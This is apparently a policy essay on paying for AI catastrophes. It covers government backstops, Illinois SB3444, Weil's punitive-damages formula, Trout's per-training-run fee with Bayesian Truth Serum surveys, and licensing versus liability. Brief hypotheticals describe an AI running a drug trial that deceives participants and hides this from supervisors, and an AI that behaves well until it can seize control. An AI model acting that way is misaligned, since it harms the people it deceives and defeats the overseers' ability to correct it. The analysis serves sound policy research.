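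Under the current rules, the government contributes only if an attack that the Treasury has certified as terrorism causes more than 200 million dollars of insured losses. Each insurer first pays an amount equal to 20 per cent of its premiums from the previous year in the lines of business covered. The government then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that amount. An insurer with 1 billion dollars of such premiums and 1.2 billion of claims would pay the first 200 million and 200 million of the remaining billion, and the government would pay 800 million. Insurers and the government together pay at most 100 billion dollars a year. The government charges nothing in advance, but the law requires it to recover some of its spending through surcharges on policyholders.

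The programme expires on 31 December 2027. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026 would extend it for seven years. We Vote Project's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* records that the House Financial Services Committee has approved an extension bill. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Even on a generous reading of this programme, half of Case B would be above the cap. An electricity failure caused by a faulty AI system also would not count as terrorism. In a comment to the Treasury in May, FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argued that the programme does not suit cyberattacks either. It proposed a separate federal scheme to reinsure cyber losses, with its own cap and a way to recover taxpayers' money.

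### What exists for AI

As of late 2026, no government is known to have set up a disaster fund for AI, passed a law that guarantees AI developers' liabilities, or given an authority the power to take over a failing developer as the FDIC takes over a bank. Some existing laws could serve part of these purposes. A 1958 American law lets the Pentagon and some other agencies promise to cover contractors for unusually hazardous risks, which might apply to an AI developer's government work but not to its public products. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but it does not let the Commission run the company or pay its victims.

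A government can also write a law after the emergency has started. Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, five months after the run on it, under an act that Parliament passed in three days. Governments can usually settle questions of money and ownership after a delay like that, but a pathogen would keep spreading in the meantime.

Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that some industry officials wanted the federal government to cover part of AI developers' liability. Gregory Allen of CSIS recommended that year that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability law, and introduce it in stages.

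The Trump administration has mostly taken the opposite approach. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee not to give AI companies a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the companies were asking for an exemption. That description fits an Illinois bill OpenAI had supported better than it fits what Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed days earlier, a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

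In October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose and repair incidents or face unspecified consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that legal experts were unsure whether existing law is strong enough to make developers pay, and that there are few precedents for dividing the blame between a developer and its customers. A month later, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that task force officials had recommended easing liability. This would make companies more willing to admit problems, but it would not give victims a new source of money.

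Congress has not settled the matter. In *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Grande (2026) reports that a House Democrat published a draft bill on 7 October that would make it easier to sue developers. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, published that month, none of the competing proposals was likely to advance soon. The Democrats won both houses in November, but not by enough to override a presidential veto.

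The word "backstop" also came up in a separate argument in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within hours, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Such a guarantee would have protected the lenders who paid for chips and buildings. A liability backstop would pay people harmed by AI, or relieve the developer of having to pay them, so support for one is not evidence of support for the other.

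### A shield without a fund

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst harms. It covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, if a model helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or did something without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a developer would not be liable if it had published a safety plan and a report on the model, followed the plan, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

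The developer would write the plan itself, and the Illinois bill set no minimum level of safety. A merely careless developer would therefore owe nothing for Case C. In a weapons case with little property damage, it could face claims if 99 people were injured but none if 100 were. Price-Anderson also limits what victims can claim, but it provides a fund in return, which the Illinois bill did not.

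Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, which usually means a bill has stalled. The record showed no later action in June, and the bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

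Illinois instead passed a law that requires outside safety audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

### How much of each case a government could bear

The sums in Cases B and C can be compared with what governments have absorbed before. Annual US output is now about $31 trillion.

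| | Amount | Share of a year's national output |
|---|---|---|
| Case B, United States | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Case C, payments of $2 million per death | $2 trillion | 6% |
| American pandemic relief, 2020–21 | $4.6 trillion | about 20% |
| Ireland's payments to its banks | €64 billion | about 40% |
| Case C, as a valuation | $14 trillion | 45% |

The American government could bear the financial cost of Case B. If it borrowed 200 billion dollars for 30 years at 4.5 per cent, repaying the debt would cost about 12 billion a year, or roughly 90 dollars per household. A country with an economy the size of Ireland's in 2008 could not, because the bill would be close to a full year's output. If an American developer's system failed in such a country, American taxpayers would have no duty to pay for it.

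Repairing an electricity network would also be slow, even with enough money. A central bank can create 200 billion dollars in an afternoon, but manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a large transformer. For Case B, a stock of spare transformers would be a more useful buffer than some of the cash.

In Case C, a rich government could pay for hospitals, vaccines and lost wages and compensate families, but no government could bring back the dead. Compensation at the rate paid after the September 11 attacks would come to 2 trillion dollars for a million deaths, less than half of what Congress spent on Covid-19 relief. A poor country would need help from others. A worse pandemic would also kill and sicken the workers whose taxes were supposed to repay the government's debt, just as the property crash that broke Ireland's banks also cut the country's tax revenue.

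In Case D, no government could pay. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks. Even a government that survived a permanent loss of control could not collect taxes if the AI systems opposed it. Ireland was rescued by outside lenders, but in Case D there would be none.

### Taking over a developer

Some governments may one day have the power to take over a failing AI developer. This would be useful when the company runs a dangerous model on its own computers, because an administrator could shut the model down, secure its weights, and stop managers from selling them to pay creditors.

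Resolution exists to keep essential services running, but a dangerous model may need to stop at once. The administrator would have to choose between these aims, which rarely conflict when a bank fails. Stopping the model would also cause harm if hospitals, power companies and cybersecurity teams relied on it. An AI developer's plan for its own failure would have to list the customers who need a replacement and where they would get one. The administrator would also need the company's engineers, who could resign.

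Taking over an AI company does not stop copies of its model that are already elsewhere. The FDIC can close a bank because the bank's debts are legal obligations that courts recognise. A copied model does not need that recognition to run, so the authorities would have to find each copy and persuade or force whoever held it to switch it off.

If thieves had taken the weights to three countries before the government stepped in, the government could act directly only against copies within its own borders. For the others it would need help from foreign authorities, as the Bank of England helped with the British subsidiary, but those authorities might not know about the copy, might be unable to reach it, or might have ordered the theft. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American developers'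 weights. If that suspicion is correct, a takeover power is much less useful.

A takeover also does little good before anyone knows which company is responsible. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the July attack and OpenAI's public admission. Until then, an official with the power to seize a developer would not have known which one to seize.

### The moral hazard of an implied rescue

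Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse help to a critical industry or to the victims of a major disaster. If so, AI developers already have a free, unwritten guarantee. In 1984, after the rescue of Continental Illinois, an American regulator told Congress that the government would not let the 11 largest banks fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in a 1990 study that these banks' share prices rose on the news, which suggests that investors valued the implied promise.

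David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said during the November 2025 dispute that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that if one of the leading developers failed, others would take its place. This makes it believable that the government would let a failed developer's shareholders lose their money. It is much less believable that the government would leave several regions without electricity or help because the developer was bankrupt.

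Shareholders have less reason to take precautions if they expect the government to rescue the company as well as the victims. The precaution against Case B was worth 3 billion dollars a year to the shareholders of a developer worth 1.5 trillion. It is still worth that much if they expect the government to pay the victims and let the company fail, but only 1.5 billion if they think there is an even chance that the government will also save the company. Lenders and suppliers who expect either kind of rescue have less reason to ask about safety, unless the government makes them share the loss.

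To limit moral hazard, a government could therefore say in advance that owners will lose everything first, as bank resolution rules do, but it might not keep that promise. Congress protected the airlines' shareholders within 11 days of the September 11 attacks in 2001, when the airlines were widely seen as victims too. A government that depended on one developer's models for defence would also find it hard to let that company close.

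### Whether insurers need a backstop

Supporters of a government backstop can point to terrorism insurance. Insurers stopped selling terrorism cover because they could not estimate their worst possible loss, and they returned when the government promised to share the largest losses. AI insurers similarly fear that one failed model could lead to thousands of claims. If the government covered losses above, say, 20 billion dollars, insurers could sell cover below that level knowing the most they could lose.

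The comparison with the terrorism programme is weaker than it looks. The owner of an insured office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it, while an AI developer can do a great deal to prevent its model from causing a disaster. A backstop for the developer's liability would therefore protect the party best placed to prevent the harm. A backstop for the businesses and households that suffer an AI failure would be closer to the terrorism programme, especially if the government could recover its payments from the developer.

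Developers also probably do not need a backstop to operate. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November despite its warning about insurance. The case for a backstop is stronger for hospitals, small software companies and other customers, whose own insurers may exclude AI and who could not survive a large claim.

Governments also find such programmes hard to end. Congress meant the terrorism programme to last three years but has extended it four times. The extensions did shift more of the risk to insurers, cutting the government's share of losses above each insurer's own contribution from 90 to 80 per cent and raising the losses needed to trigger payments from 5 million dollars to 200 million. Trout recommends similar expiry dates for any AI scheme, so that developers take on more of the risk as they become able to manage it. He would also charge developers for the guarantee before a disaster,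 based on how much risk they create, which the terrorism programme does not do.

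## Charging in advance for harm that could never be compensated

A court could collect only a small fraction of the damages after Case C and none after Case D. A government could instead make developers pay for the risk beforehand. Suppose training and releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 trillion ÷ 100,000, or $100 million. A developer that had to pay this amount, and less if the risk were smaller, would have a reason to reduce the risk.

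Two proposals from 2024 would charge in advance for harm that could never be compensated. Gabriel Weil wants courts to collect the charge after smaller accidents, and Cristian Trout wants the government to collect it before training begins. Neither proposal has become law.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Courts usually award compensatory damages, which cover what the victim lost, and sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophes they risked but did not cause.

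Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures others into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer harm worth 100,000 dollars, or 10 million in total. A system that deceives its supervisors might have done much worse, and the jury finds that releasing it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected harm is 2 billion dollars, so each patient receives another 20 million.

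This sum is large enough only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance, the developer would have expected to pay only 200 million dollars for a 2 billion dollar risk. To correct this, the court has to divide the expected harm by the chance of the accident. If the expected harm is 100 million dollars and the chance of a smaller accident is 1 in 1,000, the court must add 100 billion dollars to the damages for each such accident.

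Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, here 100 million dollars. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. If the smaller accident would do 10 million dollars of harm, CT is a thousandth of that, or 10,000 dollars. The plaintiffs' shares then add up to 100 million × (10 million ÷ 10,000), which is the same 100 billion. Weil also writes that estimating CT means finding how much harm the system has actually done. That would make CT 10 million dollars and the total award only 100 million. Only the first reading achieves his aim, because under the second the developer would have expected to pay just 100,000 dollars for a 100 million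 dollar risk.

The last term increases damages for the accidents whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve this plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only a tenth. EA is the average of this value across all compensable harm. If half of that harm comes from deception, with a value of 1, and half from ordinary software errors, with a value of 0.2, then EA is 0.6. The formula therefore raises awards for deception by two-thirds and cuts awards for software errors by two-thirds.

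### An award too large to collect

Trout thought a bill of 20 billion dollars could bankrupt many start-ups, and an award of 100 billion dollars is five times that. The next table shows the effect on a developer with 20 billion dollars to lose.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 200 | $20 billion | $100 million |
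| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $2 million |

Weil designed the formula so that a developer could not escape the charge by preventing small accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The fewer accidents there are, the more the developer pays for each. But this works only while the developer can pay. Once the chance of a small accident falls below 1 in 200, preventing more of them does cut this developer's expected payment, even if the catastrophe is as likely as before. The judgment-proof problem therefore affects the charge for small accidents as well.

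This is one reason why Weil adds compulsory insurance. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he said that existing policies seem to stop at about 10 billion dollars. If this developer had that much cover, it and its insurer together would expect to pay 30 million dollars for a 1 in 1,000 accident, still less than a third of the charge. The first catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers expected to raise at most 500 million dollars, would add only half a million dollars to that expected payment. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so that rule would have to change too.

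Insurance has a second purpose in Weil's plan. Some developers do not believe their models are dangerous, so a distant lawsuit would not worry them, but an insurer would charge them from the start.

### When no smaller accident comes first

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if the catastrophe is likely to come without warning. He argues that the proposal does not need many smaller accidents, or even one, as long as developers expect them to be likely. He also sees no strong reason to think such accidents will be rare.

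The incidents of 2026 partly support Weil, because the weak containment behind the Hugging Face intrusion could also lead to a far worse event, as he points out. They support him less in Case C. A group that uses a model to make a pathogen might succeed at its first attempt. If it failed and nobody fell ill, there would be no victim to sue. An AI system capable of taking control might also behave well until it was likely to succeed. Compulsory insurance does not solve this, because an insurer that expects no smaller accidents will charge little. Weil says that such dangers may need other policies.

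### What judges and juries would have to accept

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. The Supreme Court also limits their size, and said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1, and in the 100 billion dollar case it is 10,000 to 1. If a court cut that award to nine times the 10 million dollars of harm, the developer's expected payment would be 90,000 dollars.

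Weil thinks legislation could overcome much of this. A state could drop the recklessness requirement, and a clear statute would give companies the fair warning the Supreme Court wants them to have. It would also lead companies to expect liability before the first accident. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that courts cannot do this because they only decide cases that reach them. But Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes a political crisis over AI would change this, since making companies pay for harm is a milder step than banning their models.

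A jury would also need to put a monetary value on the catastrophe. Damages for a death usually cover only the survivors' losses, so Weil notes that this rule, read literally, would award nothing for a quick and painless extinction. He proposes that legislatures add a figure like the value of a statistical life to the damages.

Weil suggests using safety tests to estimate the probability. Suppose the tests gave a 1 in 100 chance that a model could carry out a particular kind of attack, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would do so if it could. That kind of attack would add 1 in 100,000 to the total probability. The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer released the model, without counting what the accident later revealed. Individual juries would set the figure too high or too low, but Weil argues that these errors matter little if developers expect to pay about the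 right amount on average.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of warning signs. Weil thinks that formula is arbitrary, because many of the signs are matters of degree. Trout doubts that juries' estimates would be consistent enough to guide anyone. He thinks developers might see less risk in spending their money on good lawyers than on safety.

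### A fee for each training run

Trout instead proposes a compulsory government programme. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover any uninsurable disasters that followed. In Trout's companion paper on nuclear power, developers alone would be liable for such disasters up to a cap, without anyone having to prove fault.

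A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely it was. For a 1 in 100,000 chance of a 10 trillion dollar disaster, the fee would be 100 million dollars. The government would collect it whether or not an accident happened, and without needing to know how likely a smaller accident was. Many developers could pay that fee before a training run, even if they could never pay 100 billion dollars after an accident.

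Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee because the government based it on a reactor's maximum power, so an owner could lower it only by building a smaller reactor. His own fee has a similar weakness. He recommends basing it on the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and in his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is at a given amount. Two developers that used the same adjusted amount would pay the same fee even if one took far more care. To reward care, the agency would have to ask the experts about each developer's precautions.

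### Paying experts to answer honestly

Nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that has not happened, so the agency cannot just pay experts for being right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives an example in which the group predicts that a quarter of its members will choose an answer, and half do.

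Suppose the agency asks a large group of experts whether a certain kind of model is dangerous. Before looking at any evidence, they agree that it is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. They also agree that 60 per cent of them would find worrying evidence if the model were dangerous, and 20 per cent would if it were safe.

An expert who has found such evidence thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and predicts that 50 per cent of the group will answer "dangerous". An expert who has found none puts the chance at 33 per cent and predicts that 33 per cent of the group will answer "dangerous".

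If the model is dangerous, 60 per cent answer "dangerous". The geometric average of the predictions, which the method requires, is about 42.5 per cent. Everyone who answered "dangerous" receives an information score equal to the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 42.5, or 0.34. The same calculation gives the other scores in the table. The last two columns show what each expert expects to earn before knowing the truth.

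| Answer | Score if the model is dangerous | Score if it is safe | Expected by an expert with worrying evidence | Expected by an expert without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Safe" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both experts do better by answering honestly. An expert who finds the evidence will think that others have probably found it too, and that people without it will underestimate how many have.

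A second score, which rewards accurate predictions, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If the model is dangerous, the expert who predicted 50 per cent loses 0.02 and the one who predicted 33 per cent loses 0.15. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) defines the total as the prediction score plus a fixed multiple of the information score.

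An expert benefits from honesty only if they believe that most of the others are honest. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Witkowski and Parkes showed in 2012 that the method can also fail with only three people, and that a prediction of 0 or 100 per cent can bring an unlimited penalty.

Developers are the hardest experts to keep honest, because they pay the fee. In the example, an expert with worrying evidence expects to gain about 0.3 points by being honest, so if a lie would save a developer 1 million dollars, the agency would have to pay more than 3 million dollars a point to outweigh it. Trout's cheaper solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

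### Experts who are honestly wrong

The Truth Serum cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. Suppose only 20 per cent of experts would find worrying evidence about a dangerous model, but they all believe that 60 per cent would. The dangerous model then looks exactly like a safe one. Four-fifths of the experts honestly answer "safe" and earn 0.24 points each, and the resulting fee is far too low. Experts who read the same research and have never seen an AI catastrophe could easily make such a mistake.

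Trout would regularly survey insurers, government agencies and researchers. This should expose some errors, but only if new evidence appears before the disaster. A government could also add a margin for uncertainty, as investors in catastrophe bonds do.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure that risk in advance. A government can tax carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size may pose very different risks. A jury ruling after the harm would at least know how a particular system had failed.

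The objection is fair, but it also counts against Weil's own proposal. His jury must estimate the risk as it looked in advance, the chance of the smaller accident, and the link between the two. His insurers must set a price before anything has gone wrong. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even an unwritten one, but this reply defends Trout's survey as well.

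### Where insurance becomes a tax

For Case B, Trout's fee could work as an insurance premium. It would equal the expected harm of 800 million dollars a year, and the American government could pay the victims. The 300 million dollar precaution that halves the risk would cut the fee by 400 million dollars, so the developer would buy it. But if the survey left out the precaution, buying it would not lower the fee, and the developer would have even less reason to buy it than an uninsured company, which risks losing its own money.

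No government could pay anyone after extinction, so the fee cannot insure against that risk. Trout says the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people. Such a tax can reduce the risk of extinction by changing what developers do.

The tax still needs a price for extinction. If officials value eight billion lives at the American figure of 14.1 million dollars each, a one in a million chance of extinction gives a fee of about 113 billion dollars per training run, which would stop almost all runs. If they instead value the loss at 10 trillion dollars, the fee is 10 million. The Truth Serum cannot settle which value to use, because that is a moral judgement and not an estimate of risk.

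A reserve fund would be useless after extinction, so the government might as well spend the money on reducing the risk. Trout suggests matching what developers spend on safety research. Each developer benefits from research that the others pay for, so each tends to pay too little. Under quadratic financing, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives 4 million dollars, the project gets no public money. If four developers give 1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16 million, of which 12 million comes from the fees.

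The method rewards projects that several developers value, without officials having to choose the projects. It also rewards cheating, since one developer that secretly gave its 4 million through four companies would collect the same 12 million. Trout would need rules against this. Developers may also prefer research that improves their products as well as making them safer.

### Paying the fee and carrying on

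Rich developers might pay the fee rather than reduce the risk. In a race, the delay caused by a safety test could cost a developer worth $1.5 trillion about $15 billion. If the test removed a 1 in 100,000 risk, it would save the developer a fee of $100 million. Even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $10 billion, so the developer would still gain by skipping the test.

An economist could reply that this is how such a tax should work, because a developer should go ahead if its gains exceed the harm it can expect to cause. That reasoning is acceptable for payment errors and perhaps for blackouts, but it is much less convincing when the people at risk never agreed to the bargain and might not live to benefit from it.

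People may also read a fee as permission. In a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The fine was only a few dollars, so the study is weak evidence about a fee of 100 million. But a fee based on a serious underestimate of the risk would also be too small, and a developer could claim that it had already paid for the danger.

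Trout says his programme should not fully replace regulation, and Weil says the same of liability. A government could reduce the problem by stating in law that the fee gives no right to train or release a model. Similarly, American nuclear reactor owners paid indemnity fees but still needed a licence, which the regulator could refuse or suspend.

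## Deciding when oversight must prevent harm instead of paying for it

Licensing, unlike a fee, is a form of preventive oversight, meaning rules that forbid an activity or set conditions on it before any harm occurs. Unlike payment, prevention can block a useful product by mistake, and nobody ever finds out what the product would have done. A regulator therefore needs reasons for licensing one AI model and leaving another to the courts.

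### When a rule works better than a lawsuit

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared lawsuits with safety rules and found that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. This makes sense if the company understands the danger better than officials do, because less informed officials will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. Developers may also keep quiet about what they do know. *Robust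 Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the companies best placed to learn about a new technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report honestly. Governments may know more about some dangers, such as which foreign agency is trying to steal a model's weights.

Ability to pay is a clearer test. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that liability works well only if a company's assets are nearly as large as the harm it might cause. Safety rules don't depend on those assets. A speed limit restrains even a driver with no savings, because a court can take away their licence. A large developer could pay for the failed payment service in Case A, but no developer could pay for more than a fraction of the pandemic in Case C.

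A company may also avoid a lawsuit because the harm appears years later or has many possible causes. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If victims hold the company responsible for only one harm in five, a court should award five times the loss each time. That could work for fraud, but after Case C it would mean charging 70 trillion dollars to a company that couldn't pay 14 trillion. Investigators might also never learn which model the attackers used, or whether it made any difference.

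Courts cost little until someone is hurt, but then legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, according to estimates Shavell cites. Regulators cost money every year, which is a good reason not to license the thousands of businesses that build ordinary products with AI, but not to exempt a handful of frontier developers. If Case C has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, its expected harm is 14 billion dollars a year, so an inspectorate that cost 200 million a year would be worth its budget if it cut the risk by one-seventieth. That budget leaves out the delay to useful models, which would probably cost more than the inspectors.

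All four considerations favour lawsuits in Case A. In Case C, three favour rules and the fourth, knowledge, is divided. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that it is generally best to use both lawsuits and rules, because regulators know too little and companies may be unable to pay or may never face a suit. So a developer that has obeyed the rules should still be liable for harm that further reasonable care would have prevented. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would instead have protected any developer that followed its own safety plan.

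### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Regulators often have to decide about a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Two 1974 papers, one by the economist Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a reason to delay a choice that can't be undone.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may contain valuable genetic information. Clearing the land now would destroy the forest for good, whereas an owner who waits can learn more about it and still clear it next year. Economists call the gain from waiting for this information the quasi-option value.

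Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose that releasing them now brings benefits worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 150, and that waiting a year for tests reduces the benefits by 3 because they arrive later.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 5% × 150 | 2.5 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, and release it only if it is safe | 95% × (10 − 3) | 6.65 |
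| Wait, learn nothing, and release it anyway | (10 − 3) − 5% × 150 | −0.5 |
| Never release | | 0 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that considered only "now" or "never" would approve the release. Waiting is better than releasing now by 4.15 if the tests reveal the danger but worse if they reveal nothing, so the case for delay depends on learning something from them. If the tests never raised a false alarm, waiting would be better than immediate release as long as they caught at least 42 per cent of dangerous models.

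In the example, releasing now is worse than never releasing if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 15, so someone can then oppose the release without any argument about waiting. At a 10 per cent chance, releasing now is worth minus 5.

Delay can even increase the danger if researchers learn nothing in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so people live with each model's danger for longer. The advances themselves become safer only if researchers use the extra time to make them safer.

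In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed brings a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control. Doing safety research first cuts this to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The 8 per cent depends on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. Gan based the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, so the figures illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast.

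The source of the knowledge also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some knowledge about AI does arrive this way, such as better methods for inspecting existing models. Other knowledge comes only from building and using stronger models.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together. They find that the best protection against the worst case is a hard cap on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This result holds whatever the developer privately knows. A developer that chooses to go slower than the cap keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits the public. But harm in their model grows smoothly with scale, so the model does not describe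 a single advance that ends human control.

### Risks that leave nobody to try again

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that ordinary risk management does not apply to ruin, a loss that ends any chance of recovery, as when a gambler loses everything. One reason is that small risks accumulate when they are repeated. A 1 per cent annual risk of ruin may look acceptable, but the chance of surviving a century of it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

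| Risk of ruin in the first year | How the risk changes | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays the same | 37% |
| 0.1% | Stays the same | 90% |
| 1% | Halves every ten years | 86% |
| 1% | Halves every year | 98% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. The last two rows show that this conclusion is too strong when people can reduce the risk quickly enough. Their argument is strongest against a race in which each new generation of models is another gamble on similar terms.

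They also argue that permanent, total destruction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. Taken literally, this would make decisions impossible. Refusing a technology can also carry a tiny risk of ruin, for example if an AI system would have helped to stop a pandemic, and nobody can compare two infinite losses.

Their limits on precaution are more useful. They would apply it only where harm could spread through a whole system and could not be undone. In their view, that includes genetically modified crops, which breed with wild plants and cannot then be separated from them, but not nuclear power on a modest scale, because its accidents stay local. By the same test, a regulator would leave Case A to ordinary risk management and apply precaution to Case C, to extinction or permanent loss of control in Case D, and to publishing the weights of a dangerous model.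 The regulator would have to judge whether the harm could spread, but would not need to estimate its probability.

That judgement can be wrong. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier for human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues could correctly reply that a clean record cannot rule out ruin, but officials who accepted only evidence that rules out ruin could never relax a precaution.

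### Fat tails and guessed probabilities

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by its cost works well when very large losses are rare enough. Suppose a loss of 1 billion dollars has a 10 per cent chance each year, and a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely. The expected loss each year is then 100 million dollars, plus 10 million, plus 1 million, and so on, which adds up to about 111 million.

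If a disaster ten times larger is only ten times less likely, each tenfold step adds another 100 million dollars to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing as the analyst adds larger disasters. Statisticians call such a risk fat-tailed. Its largest event can outweigh all the others together, as a pandemic can outweigh many years of ordinary disease.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change. His "dismal theorem" showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected harm from an uncertain catastrophe is infinite. This is because limited evidence cannot rule out extreme outcomes, and as outcomes get worse, the harm grows faster than their probability falls.

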